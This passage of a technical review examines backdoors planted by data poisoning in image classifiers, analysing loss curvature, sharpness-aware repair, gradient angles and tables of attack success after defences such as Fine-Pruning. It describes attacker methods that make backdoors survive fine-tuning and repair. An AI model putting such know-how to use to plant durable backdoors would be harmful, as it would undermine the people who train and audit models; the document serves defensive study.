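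Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They argue that any stronger feature would make a better trigger. They define a feature's strength as how much the network's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. To illustrate the definition, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 and compared networks that had seen different numbers of triggered images. Their approach can help someone who has the poisoned training data, but not an owner who has only the finished network and some clean examples.

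Such an owner cannot identify a backdoor from low variance alone, because a legitimate feature that occurs in only a few clean images also contributes little variance. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many features a network needs are this rare. Removing the network's response to every low-variance direction would remove some backdoors, but it would also make the network worse at recognising unusual but legitimate inputs.

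## Flat and sharp minima around backdoored weights (2023–2024)

In the linear model, a backdoor fades faster when the clean loss has more curvature along the trigger direction. The loss of a deep network also has curvature, which researchers can measure without knowing the trigger. Their results seem to conflict. According to two papers from 2023 and 2024, backdoored networks sit in sharper minima than clean ones, and moving them to flatter minima removes the backdoor. Another paper from 2024 finds that a backdoor in a flat region is harder to remove.

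### How to measure curvature

When the weights change from θ to θ + d and d is small, the loss is approximately

L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ) · d + ½dᵀHd.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the gradient of weight i changes as weight j increases. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so only the last term matters. If the weights move a distance r along a vector u of length 1, the loss rises by about

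½r² × uᵀHu

where uᵀHu is the curvature along u. The largest curvature in any direction is the largest eigenvalue of H, λmax. The sum of all the eigenvalues is the trace, and dividing it by the number of weights gives the average curvature.

A minimum can be much sharper in one direction than in a typical random direction. One backdoored image classifier described below has a λmax of 574 and a trace of 6,626 spread over about 11 million weights. A step of length 0.05 raises its loss by about 0.7 along the sharpest direction, but by less than 0.000001 in a typical random direction.

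The Hessian H of such a network has more than 100 trillion entries, too many to store, but a computer can multiply H by a vector without storing H. If it starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by H, the vector turns towards the sharpest direction, and each multiplication stretches it by a factor that approaches λmax.

### Sharper minima in backdoored networks

*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* reports λmax, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, as 20.1 for a clean 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and between 564 and 716 for networks with four kinds of backdoor, planted by poisoning 10% of the training images. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), four of whom had worked on that paper, tested four more kinds in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*. They give values from 514 to 718 for all eight, 26 to 36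 times the clean network's figure, and calculated each Hessian from a single batch of 200 images. They also found sharp minima in five deeper network designs with a patch trigger, and in a 34-layer network trained on 12 classes of ImageNet.

Both papers explain the difference in the same way. A backdoored network has to fit two kinds of data at once, and this supposedly forces it into a sharper minimum. The repair should then be to move it somewhere flatter. The 2023 paper fine-tuned different parts of each network on 1% of the clean data and measured the curvature again:

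| Network | Patch: λmax | Patch: attack success | Overlaid image: λmax | Overlaid image: attack success | Trigger differs per image: λmax | Trigger differs per image: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 573.8 | 100 | 715.5 | 100 | 564.2 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 556.1 | 98.3 | 541.7 | 97.3 | 446.5 | 93.6 |
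| Natural gradient, last layer | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Either curvature and attack success both fell, or neither did. Ordinary fine-tuning of all layers was enough to lower both, but it also cut the patch network's clean accuracy from 93.0% to 85.9%.

The learning rate may explain why fine-tuning worked. For the patch network, the linear model's stability limit, 2/λmax, is a learning rate of 0.0035, which rises to 0.0066 with a momentum of 0.9. Fine-tuning used 0.01, so its steps probably overshot the minimum along the sharpest directions until the weights reached a flatter region. The original training could settle in such a sharp minimum because its learning rate had fallen to 0.001 or less by the end. If this is right, sharpness makes a backdoor easier to remove, as long as the learning rate is high enough.

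The repaired networks are a problem for the idea that flatness itself removes backdoors. Their λmax is well below the clean network's 20.1, so the repair did not just return them to the clean network's curvature. This may be because the repaired networks are more confident in their predictions. With cross-entropy and two classes, the curvature contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right label. This factor, which also slows decay in the linear model, falls from 0.09 to 0.001 as p rises from 90% to 99.9%. Training hard on a few clean images can therefore lower the measured curvature just by making the network more confident.

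Karim and colleagues tested flatness more directly. Their repair minimises

clean loss + η_F × Tr(F) + a penalty on changing weights that matter for clean data

where Tr(F) is the average squared length of the gradient on a single example, which they use as a cheap stand-in for the trace of the Hessian, and η_F sets its strength. Across eight backdoors, attack success averaged 1.5% with the full method and 4.6% without the Tr(F) term. The term helped, but most of the repair happened without it.

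For the four backdoors that appear in both papers' curvature tables, the repaired networks have identical λmax, trace and attack success to the second decimal place, even though the two repair algorithms are different. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce this match, so the second table is not independent confirmation of the first.

### Why the natural gradient changes the last layer

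Ordinary fine-tuning of the last layer left the backdoor in place, but natural-gradient fine-tuning of the same 5,120 weights removed it. The natural gradient changes the step to

θ_new = θ − ηF⁻¹∇L(θ)

where F, the Fisher information matrix, is the average of ggᵀ over the examples and g is the gradient of the log-probability of the right label. Close to a minimum, F approximates the Hessian. The method also penalises changes to weights that matter for clean data, but removing this penalty made little difference.

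*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* claims that ordinary gradient descent gets stuck in bad local minima when it trains only one layer. This cannot be right, because with all other layers frozen, the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the last layer's weights, so all its local minima are equally good.

A better explanation is that gradient descent moves slowly along directions that the clean data barely use. In the linear model, each step on clean data multiplies the trigger's weight by 1 − ηV, where η is the learning rate and V is the variance of the clean data along the trigger. The natural gradient divides the step by V, so the factor becomes 1 − η for any V. With η = 0.01 and V = 0.0001, the weight halves in 69 steps with the natural gradient, compared with 693,000 steps with ordinary gradient descent.

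The results of a longer run of ordinary fine-tuning also fit this explanation. After 2,500 passes through the clean data instead of 100, attack success had fallen to 7.1% for the overlaid image and 57.1% for the trigger that differs per image, but only to 82.3% for the patch. The triggers seem to fade at different rates, as expected if their directions matter to different extents for clean data.

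The natural gradient can't move the weights in a direction that has no effect on the network's outputs on clean data, because both the gradient and the corresponding entry of F are zero. On CIFAR-10, 500 images give F at most 500 nonzero eigenvalues for 5,120 weights, so F has no exact inverse, and an implementation must add a small constant to it or use a substitute. Either way, the weights stay fixed in the directions that have no effect. Since the repair worked, the last-layer weights behind these backdoors must have affected the clean loss at least slightly.

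### Which loss was sharp

The 2023 paper reports computing the loss on the clean training set. Karim and colleagues report the same figures but describe the data as training samples with their true labels, and their theorem includes triggered images with true labels. A backdoored network confidently misclassifies triggered images. If the measured loss included these images, the network's weights are not at a minimum of that loss, and high curvature could come from the triggered images alone.

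The theorem concerns how fast gradients can change. For clean examples, Karim and colleagues assume a constant L_c such that

‖∇ℓ(θ₁) − ∇ℓ(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_c‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

and they assume a similar constant L_b for triggered examples with true labels. They argue that a small change to a few sensitive weights switches the backdoor off. The gradient on triggered images then changes a lot, while the gradient on clean images hardly changes, so L_b must be larger than L_c. Since λmax for the combined data can't exceed the larger constant, they conclude that backdoored networks tend to be sharper.

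However, a higher upper limit on curvature doesn't mean the actual curvature is higher. The limit for clean examples, L_c, is the same in both networks, so the theorem gives no reason for the clean loss to be sharper around backdoored weights. Its argument also assumes that backdoors are easy to switch off, which is hard to reconcile with how often they survive fine-tuning.

### A backdoor that fine-tuning cannot leave

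Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, studied flatness from the attacker's side. They first examined ordinary patch backdoors in 18-layer classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs. On the straight line from a backdoored network to its fine-tuned version, the clean loss stayed level while the backdoor loss rose and attack success fell to almost zero. This is consistent with the low-loss paths found earlier, but here fine-tuning itself moved the network from one end to the other.

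They then trained networks to reach flatter regions of the loss on clean and poisoned data together, along with other changes meant to prevent forgetting. Along the line between the weights of one of these networks and those of its fine-tuned version, the backdoor loss and attack success hardly changed. Early in fine-tuning, gradients on clean data were also much smaller than in networks with ordinary backdoors. On traffic signs, fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 cut attack success to 3.1% for an ordinary patch backdoor but left it at 100% for the new kind.

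Each plot shows the loss along a single line, and the gradients show the slope of the loss. Neither measures λmax, so the results can't be compared directly with Karim and colleagues' figures.

The learning rate again made a large difference to ordinary backdoors. The patch backdoor on traffic signs had an attack success rate of 3.1% at a learning rate of 0.01, but 93.3% at 0.005. If the backdoor decayed slowly and steadily, halving the learning rate would double the time needed to weaken it. This large a change looks more like the instability described above, although a threshold in attack success could also make a gradual change look sudden.

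### Two weights, several curvatures

A network with two weights shows how both sides can be right. Let weight a handle ordinary inputs and weight b handle the trigger, with

clean loss = a²/2

backdoor loss = 50(b − 1)².

The backdoor works at b = 1, and a network without it has b = 0. If the attacker poisons 10% of the training data, training minimises

0.9 × a²/2 + 0.1 × 50(b − 1)² = 0.45a² + 5(b − 1)².

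The backdoored network's training loss has its minimum at a = 0 and b = 1, where the curvature is 0.9 along a and 10 along b. A clean network trained on a²/2 alone has a curvature of 1 along a and 0 along b. Measured by largest curvature, the backdoored network is therefore ten times as sharp as the clean one, each on its own training loss.

However, the owner fine-tunes on the clean loss, whose curvatures are 1 and 0 at both points. The clean loss is flat along b, so its gradient in that direction is zero and fine-tuning never moves b. The sharp direction comes from the backdoor loss, which the owner cannot see.

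Now suppose the triggered inputs in the same mixture are given their true labels, and their loss is 50b². The combined loss is 0.45a² + 5b². Its curvature along b is again 10, but it also has a gradient of 10 at b = 1, so training on it would remove the backdoor. A backdoored network could therefore look sharp on a correctly labelled mixture while its clean loss stays flat.

Flatness helps the attacker when it reduces the curvature of the backdoor loss. Suppose fine-tuning moves b from 1 to 0.8 through some connection that this simple model leaves out. With a backdoor loss of 50(b − 1)², the loss rises from 0 to 2. If this is a cross-entropy loss, the network then gives the attacker's label a probability of only 14%. With a flatter loss of 5(b − 1)², the loss rises to 0.2, and the probability is still 82%.

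One of Karim and colleagues' own experiments fits this. They let the attacker penalize sharpness when planting a patch backdoor. Before any repair, the attack success rate was 76.0% with the strongest penalty, compared with 100% for the ordinary backdoor. After their repair, the rates were 7.0% and 1.9%. Flatness therefore made the backdoor harder to plant and slightly harder to remove.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

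Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, is a general training method that looks for flat minima. Instead of lowering the loss at the current weights, it lowers the highest loss within a small distance ρ of them. Each step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch.
2. Move the weights uphill by ε = ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at θ + ε.
4. Return to θ and take an ordinary step with this second gradient.

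If the loss rises steeply around θ, the gradient SAM computes at the perturbed weights is large even when the gradient at θ is tiny. SAM can therefore keep moving weights that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes.

It leaves b unchanged in the two-weight network above. The gradient of a²/2 has no component along b, so the uphill step changes only a, and the second gradient has no component along b either. Flattening the clean loss can't remove a backdoor whose weights don't affect that loss.

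The result changes if the two tasks interact. Let the clean loss be

½a²(1 + 9b²).

The loss on clean data is zero at a = 0 for every b, so ordinary fine-tuning still leaves the backdoor at b = 1. But the curvature along a is now 10 at b = 1 and 1 at b = 0, so the backdoored network is sharper on clean data, as Karim and colleagues reported for real networks.

With real batches, a is never exactly zero. If SAM moves it uphill by about 0.1, the gradient along b there is 9a²b, or roughly 0.09b. At a learning rate of 0.01, each step shrinks b by about 0.09%, so b halves in under 800 steps and SAM removes this backdoor using only clean data.

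### Repairing networks with SAM

*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) first examined why ordinary fine-tuning failed on a network with an overlaid-image trigger. Fine-tuning on 5% of the clean data for 100 passes reduced attack success only from 97.7% to 82.2%. In the last convolutional layer, the norm (size) of each neuron's weight vector hardly changed. The gradients on a batch of 256 clean images were very small for all 512 neurons, and no larger for those that responded most to the trigger.

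They also noticed that neurons with a stronger response to the trigger tended to have larger weight norms. This held across ten backdoors, and it agrees with the large weights that Li, Jiang and Yi found in backdoor filters. Their repair, FT-SAM, therefore allows larger weights to move further during the uphill step:

ε = ρT²g / ‖Tg‖

where T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. If two weights of 2 and 0.1 have the same gradient, ordinary SAM moves them equally far. FT-SAM moves the larger one 400 times as far.

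On CIFAR-10, with the same 5% of the clean data and the same learning rate of 0.01, the attack success rates were, in per cent:

| Trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 93.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Overlaid image | 97.7 | 82.2 | 4.9 |
| Visible, different for each image | 98.4 | 65.9 | 1.1 |
| Invisible, different for each image | 97.1 | 90.0 | 2.8 |
| Faint, slowly varying pattern | 99.1 | 93.9 | 3.8 |
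| Slight warping | 98.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Average of ten backdoors | 95.7 | 38.8 | 2.5 |

Average clean accuracy was 92.1% after FT-SAM and 91.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, FT-SAM reduced average attack success to 1.2%, compared with 41.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, but its clean accuracy was 3.6 points lower.

These are large effects. The two-weight example suggests that SAM would have failed if clean data had no influence on the weights behind these backdoors. Clean data must therefore affect some of those weights, even where the ordinary gradient is too small to change them much.

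It is less clear that flatness is the reason FT-SAM weakens backdoors. FT-SAM also reduced weight norms overall, and shrank the largest the most. Zhu and colleagues think this stops a few neurons from dominating the network's decisions. Because the norms shrank and the loss flattened together, the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Results for ordinary fine-tuning again differ widely between studies. With 1% of the clean data and a learning rate of 0.01, Zhu and colleagues' network had an attack success rate of 88.0% for the overlaid image and a clean accuracy of 92.1%. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* used the same network design, and its corresponding figures were 4.8% and 87.6%. Perhaps fine-tuning pushed only the second network out of its original minimum, which would also explain its lower accuracy. In the 2023 paper's networks, where fine-tuning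 already worked, using SAM on all layers lowered attack success by only 2 points for the overlaid image and 1 point for the patch.

The table also doesn't fit neatly with the explanation based on input directions. Under that explanation, fine-tuning should remove a backdoor whose trigger differs from image to image, as it did in Xu, Liu and colleagues' study, but here such a backdoor kept 65.9%. With twice as much clean data, it kept 10.4%. The contrast between the patch and the overlaid image is more stable. Wu and colleagues found that most repairs worked well against the patch, while the overlaid image remained difficult on all four of their datasets.

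### When the backdoor is already flat

If SAM removes backdoors by moving networks away from sharp places, it should struggle when the network is already in a flat one. Pham and colleagues provide a test. They planted patch backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without the search for flatness, and with and without the rest of their method. The attack success rates after three repairs were, in per cent:

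| How the backdoor was planted | Fine-tuning, rate 0.005 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | Fine-tuning with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Flatness only | 28.6 | 3.1 | 99.99 |
| Rest of the method only | 96.3 | 40.5 | 6.1 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the second row, a backdoor planted with flatness alone survived SAM completely. SAM's second gradient is small where the surroundings are flat, so it probably moved the weights very little. Ordinary fine-tuning at the higher learning rate of 0.01 removed the backdoor, but clean accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 90.5% after SAM.

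Flatness by itself therefore protected the backdoor mainly against a repair that searches for flat minima, while the rest of the method protected it mainly against ordinary fine-tuning. In these results, whether flatness made a backdoor harder to remove depended on the repair and on what else the attacker did.

### Sharpness depends on the scale of the weights

Measured curvature can also change when the network does not. Take a ReLU neuron with incoming weight p and outgoing weight q, so that the output for a positive input x is pqx. Suppose the correct output is x and the average of x² is 1. With half the squared error as the loss,

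clean loss = ½(pq − 1)².

Any positive weights with pq = 1 give a perfect network, and the largest curvature there is

λmax = p² + q².

The sharpness is 2 at p = q = 1 and 100.01 at p = 0.1 and q = 10. The two networks give the same output on every input, so one can't have a backdoor that the other lacks, but the second appears about 50 times as sharp. This gap is larger than the one Karim and colleagues measured between backdoored and clean networks.

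Batch normalisation allows the same rescaling within one layer. Halving all the weights that feed into a neuron's sum leaves its output unchanged but quadruples the curvature along those weights. Weight decay can therefore raise measured sharpness without changing what the network does.

One remedy is to measure changes relative to the size of each weight. If p becomes p(1 + δ₁) and q becomes q(1 + δ₂), the loss at a perfect network is

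½((1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) − 1)²

which depends only on δ₁ and δ₂. Its largest curvature is 2 for both networks. FT-SAM's uphill step uses this kind of relative distance, which Zhu and colleagues borrowed from an earlier version of SAM designed to ignore rescaling.

Karim and colleagues' λmax values are ordinary eigenvalues, which depend on the scale of the weights. They trained their clean and backdoored networks with similar settings, so a huge difference in scale is unlikely. But Zhu and colleagues found that backdoor neurons have unusually large weights, so the scales may well differ systematically. Measuring relative curvature on clean images only would show how much of the 26- to 36-fold gap remains.

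## Clean and backdoor gradients at right angles (2024)

Fine-tuning on clean data moves the weights along the gradient of the clean loss. Whether a step damages a backdoor therefore depends on the angle between this gradient and the gradient of the backdoor loss. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured this angle for 13 kinds of backdoor in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*. They argue that it is usually close to 90 degrees, so clean training moves the weights in directions that hardly affect the backdoor.

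### A fast task followed by a slow one

After training on a new task, a neural network often does much worse on the old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Zhang and colleagues treat the backdoor as the old task and normal classification as the new one, so a backdoor that survives clean training is a case where catastrophic forgetting did not occur.

They chose this order because networks learn backdoors quickly. When they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 photographs with a patch trigger, attack success reached 100% within 10 passes through the poisoned data, while clean accuracy was still 71%. After 100 passes, clean accuracy was 94%. All 13 backdoors followed this pattern, with attack success of at least 93% after 10 passes.

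The two tasks still overlap, because a network with 71% accuracy has already learned much of the clean task. The poisoned images also stayed in the data throughout, so they could keep reinforcing the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with the patch trigger, training for 10 passes through the poisoned data and then 100 passes through clean data alone. During the clean passes, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%. Attack success was 100% before and after them.

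This backdoor survived even though the network misclassified 27% of clean images when clean training began. Several earlier results suggested that fine-tuning is better at removing backdoors from networks that make many mistakes. But the experiment covers one network and one trigger, and the paper doesn't give the learning rate. In Lin and colleagues' study, fine-tuning did remove a patch backdoor from an 18-layer network.

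### The network as a linear function of its weights

To explain the result, Zhang and colleagues replace the network with a simpler one. Let θ_b be the weights when clean training begins, and let f(x; θ) be one of the network's outputs, such as its score for the attacker's label. For weights near θ_b,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_b) + φ(x) · (θ − θ_b)

where φ(x) is the gradient of the output, not of the loss, with respect to the weights at θ_b. This is the tangent line of ordinary calculus, with millions of weights in place of one variable. The output can still depend on the image in a complicated way. Only its dependence on the weights is linear.

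In this approximation, a step of size η that raises the output on x moves the weights by ηφ(x). It changes the output on another input x′ by

η × φ(x) · φ(x′).

The product φ(x) · φ(x′) is the neural tangent kernel. If it is zero, training on x leaves the output on x′ alone.

Now let θ_c be the weights after clean training. Zhang and colleagues assume that

φ(x_b) · (θ_c − θ_b) = 0

for every triggered input x_b. Their theorem then states that

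f(x_b; θ_c) = f(x_b; θ_b)

so the backdoor works exactly as before.

The assumption already contains nearly all of this conclusion. The product φ(x_b) · (θ_c − θ_b) is the only term in the approximation that could change the output, and the assumption sets it to zero. The theorem doesn't explain why clean training would move the weights at right angles to φ(x_b).

*Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) studies a training method that enforces the right angle by storing the gradients φ(x) of old examples and removing from each new step any part that lies along them. It proves a counterpart to the theorem, showing that in the linear approximation the outputs on the stored examples never change. Ordinary fine-tuning does not enforce the right angle, so only measurements can show whether it occurs.

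Unused input directions can put the two gradients at right angles, but inputs at right angles do not guarantee this. In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021) constructed two tasks whose inputs are all perpendicular to each other. A one-layer linear model forgets nothing about the first task while it learns the second. A two-layer linear model can represent exactly the same functions but may forget, because both tasks use the second layer.

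The two-weight network q(px + s) from the section on low-loss paths illustrates the approximation. At p = 0.5 and q = 2, the trigger adds q = 2 to the output. For the clean input x = 1, the output is pq, and its gradient with respect to (p, q) is (2, 0.5). The gradient of the trigger's effect is (0, 1), which is at an angle of 76 degrees to the clean gradient.

In the earlier example, new clean data required the product pq to rise from 1 to 1.1. Fine-tuning moves the weights along (2, 0.5), whose squared length is 4.25, so the linear approximation predicts that the trigger's effect rises by

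0.1 × 0.5 / 4.25 = 0.012.

This matches the exact result of 2.012. The approximation is less accurate for larger changes. If pq has to rise from 1 to 4, the approximation gives a trigger effect of 2.35, but gradient descent with small steps gives 2.51.

### A bound for angles that are not exactly 90 degrees

Zhang and colleagues also give a bound for backdoors whose gradients are only roughly perpendicular to the clean ones. It uses squared error as the loss. Let R_before and R_after be the average squared error on triggered inputs with the attacker's labels, before and after clean training. Let D be the average squared change that clean training causes in the outputs on those inputs. Since (a + b)² is never more than 2a² + 2b²,

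R_after ≤ 2R_before + 2D.

A well-learned backdoor has a small R_before, so what matters is D.

The bound on D assumes that the matrix Φ_c, whose columns are the gradients φ(x) of the n clean examples, has an inverse. This assumption defeats the purpose of the bound. A matrix has an inverse only if it is square and its columns span the whole space, so the clean gradients would have to span all of weight space, and only the zero vector would be perpendicular to all of them. A backdoor's gradient could then be perpendicular to the clean ones only if small changes to the weights had no effect on the backdoor.

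The assumption is also unrealistic, because an 18-layer network of this type has about 11 million weights, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. In the two-weight network, every clean gradient is a multiple of (2, 0.5), so they all lie on one line instead of spanning the plane.

The bound itself can be saved by using the Gram matrix

K = Φ_cᵀΦ_c

which has one row and one column for each clean example and contains the products of the clean gradients with one another. It has an inverse as long as no clean gradient is a combination of the others, even when there are far more weights than examples. Let r be the vector of residuals, meaning the correct outputs on the clean examples minus the current ones. The derivation then has three steps:

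1. Gradient descent on clean data moves the weights only along combinations of clean gradients, so θ_c − θ_b = Φ_c a for some vector a.
2. To fit the clean data, the outputs must change by r. This requires Ka = r, so a = K⁻¹r.
3. If the columns of Φ_b are the gradients of n_b triggered inputs, their outputs change by Φ_bᵀΦ_c K⁻¹r.

It follows that

D ≤ (1/n_b) × ‖Φ_cᵀΦ_b‖² × ‖K⁻¹‖² × ‖r‖².

The square of the first norm is the sum of the squares of all products between clean and triggered gradients. The norm of K⁻¹ is 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of K. Together these give the same bound that Zhang and colleagues state, so the error is only in their derivation. Bennani and colleagues use the Gram matrix in their formula. They also penalise movement away from the starting weights, which adds a constant to the diagonal of K and guarantees that K has an inverse.

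The bound is zero if every clean gradient is perpendicular to every triggered one. It is also zero if the residuals are zero, whatever the angles, because further training on clean data doesn't change a network that already fits that data. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020) make the same point about forgetting in general in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*. A trained network that classifies 94% of clean images correctly has small residuals on most of them, which protects its backdoor even if the gradients aren't perpendicular.

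Zhang and colleagues also conclude that clean training weakens a backdoor whose gradients overlap strongly with the clean ones. An upper bound can't show this, because a large overlap allows a large change in the outputs but doesn't require one, and the change may even favour the attacker. Doan and colleagues link overlap to forgetting, but they define forgetting as the squared change in the outputs, so improvements count as forgetting too.

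The bound is also on squared error, not attack success. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks* (2025) discusses this work under research without bounds on attack success. A rough bound on attack success can be derived for two classes, with 1 as the attacker's label, 0 as the other label and 0.5 as the threshold. The attack fails on an input only if the squared error there is at least 0.25, so the share of failures is at most R_after/0.25. If R_after is 0.02, attack success is at least 92%.

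This holds only while the gradients φ(x) stay roughly constant. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested related conditions in wide image classifiers. On a subset of CIFAR-10, their measure of how much the gradients change with the weights was many orders of magnitude above the limit that one theory of fast training requires. When they trained such networks fully on one task after another, the weights kept moving a long way, even in very wide ones. The 100 clean passes that raised accuracy from 73% to 91% were probably not close to linear, though a short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate probably comes closer.

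### Measuring the angle

Zhang and colleagues took batches of clean and triggered images, with a batch size of 1,024. They computed the average gradient of the loss over each batch with respect to all the weights, giving two vectors g_c and g_b, and then

angle = arccos( g_c · g_b / (‖g_c‖ ‖g_b‖) ).

For the patch trigger, the angle was 72.4 degrees after 10 passes through the training data and 78.8 degrees after 100. For the composite attack, whose trigger combines ordinary features from the dataset, the angles were 40.0 and 43.0 degrees. A network trained without a backdoor had angles of 31.1 and 42.3 degrees. The paper doesn't explain what replaced the triggered images for that network, but a second batch of clean images would be a natural choice. If so, the composite backdoor was about as close to the clean task as one batch of clean images was to another.

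The 2024 paper treats an angle of about 70 degrees as a sign of orthogonality and cites Mirzadeh and colleagues for this threshold. Mirzadeh and colleagues give no such threshold and show only that the gradients of different tasks come closer to 90 degrees in wider networks. At 70 degrees the cosine is 0.34, a considerable overlap. Two random directions in a space of 11 million dimensions typically differ from a right angle by about 0.02 degrees, so even the patch backdoor's gradient overlaps with the clean task's far more than chance would produce.

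After 100 passes, seven of the 13 backdoors were above 70 degrees and an eighth was at 69.96. The measurement seems too variable for a precise cut-off at 70. For a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the image, with 10% poisoned data and full confidence in the attacker's label, one of the paper's tables gives 59.8 degrees and another gives 73.8. The angle also increased with the size of the network. With a patch trigger, it was 59.7 degrees in a small network with four convolutional layers, 68.5 with six and 76.2 with eight, although the attack worked at least 99% of the time in all three.

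The angle between average gradients also doesn't quite test the theorem's condition, because an average can be perpendicular to the weights' movement when the individual gradients are not. Suppose clean training moves the weights along (1, 0), and two triggered inputs have the output gradients (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Their average, (0, 1), is perpendicular to the movement, but the output rises on the first input and falls on the second, so the backdoor may stop working on one of them.

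### Separate backdoors are easier to remove

If a backdoor's gradients are nearly perpendicular to the clean ones, clean training should leave the backdoor intact. Zhang and colleagues predict that such backdoors are nonetheless easier to remove with repairs that target them. A backdoor that is separate from the clean task probably depends on weights that the clean task doesn't need, so pruning can remove those weights without much damage to the clean task.

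They tested four repairs. Besides Fine-Pruning, they used the method that trains a network to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, a method that prunes neurons sensitive to small disturbances, and one that makes the network forget what it has learned and then relearn the clean task. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 after each repair, in per cent, with the triggers in order of their angle after 100 passes:

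| Trigger | Angle | Fine-Pruning | Imitation | Pruning sensitive neurons | Forgetting and relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 78.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Patch tuned to the network | 75.2 | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Patch that varies | 73.8 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Generated faint noise (Lira) | 72.8 | 60.4 | 100 | 21.7 | 2.0 |
| Overlaid image | 72.6 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 14.1 | 2.0 |
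| Faint stripes (SIG) | 72.2 | 79.1 | 96.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Visible, different for each image | 70.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Invisible, different for each image | 70.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Slight warping | 65.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Learned change of style | 64.5 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 16.5 | 4.0 |
| Photo filter | 62.4 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Reflection | 61.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 94.3 | 27.0 |
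| Composite | 43.0 | 91.3 | 93.9 | 94.9 | 52.4 |

The two ends of the table fit the prediction. Every repair removed the patch backdoor, which has the largest angle, and none removed the composite backdoor, which has the smallest. Pruning can't easily remove a backdoor whose trigger consists of features the network needs for clean images.

Between these extremes, the angle says little. Fine-Pruning reduced attack success below 6% for five of the seven backdoors above 70 degrees and for four of the six below, which is almost the same proportion. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation between a large angle and a low attack success rate after Fine-Pruning is only about 0.17. (The paper also reports identical clean accuracy and attack success after Fine-Pruning for the tuned patch and the warping, so one of these entries may be a copying error.)

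SIG and Lira are the clearest exceptions among the backdoors with angles above 70 degrees. SIG adds faint stripes to images that keep their correct labels, and Lira uses a second network to generate noise that people can't see. Both survived Fine-Pruning and imitation, but forgetting and relearning removed them. Zhang and colleagues list SIG among the backdoors with angles below 65 degrees, where it would be less of an exception, but their table gives its angle as 72.2 degrees.

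Correct labels may have helped SIG survive pruning, as they may have in *Temporal Poisoning*, but Fine-Pruning cut another backdoor with correct labels to 3.7%. The result for Lira may be specific to CIFAR-10, since Fine-Pruning and imitation both reduced Lira to below 1% on traffic signs. SIG stayed at 59.5% after Fine-Pruning and 84.3% after imitation on the same data. Fine-Pruning reduced the photo filter to 0.6% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 77.8% on traffic signs.

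Results for these repairs also depend on details of the code. *TARE* reports that in its first version of Fine-Pruning, the fine-tuning step refilled the pruned channels, which left an ordinary fine-tuned network.

Changing one trigger in several ways gives a fairer test than comparing different triggers. Zhang and colleagues trained backdoors that work only on images from one class, so that the network has to recognise both the trigger and the class. This reduced the angle for the patch from about 79 degrees to between 47 and 50, and made the backdoor harder to remove:

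| Patch works on | Angle | No repair | Fine-Pruning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | 79.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Aeroplanes, labelled as cars | 50.3 | 96.3 | 7.2 | 11.9 |
| Cats, labelled as frogs | 49.4 | 91.6 | 50.1 | 43.1 |
| Horses, labelled as trucks | 46.9 | 96.3 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

All figures except the angles are attack success rates in per cent. The results go in the predicted direction, but the angle can't explain why the backdoor for cats survived so much better than the other two. The backdoor for horses had an angle only 4 degrees larger than the composite attack's, but Fine-Pruning reduced its success rate to 9.1%, compared with 91.3% for the composite attack.

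They also trained networks to be less confident in the attacker's label. At the lowest setting, the angle for the patch fell from 78.6 to 66.4 degrees, and attack success after Fine-Pruning rose from 3.7% to 13.8%. The effect was smaller but in the same direction for the overlaid image and the warping.

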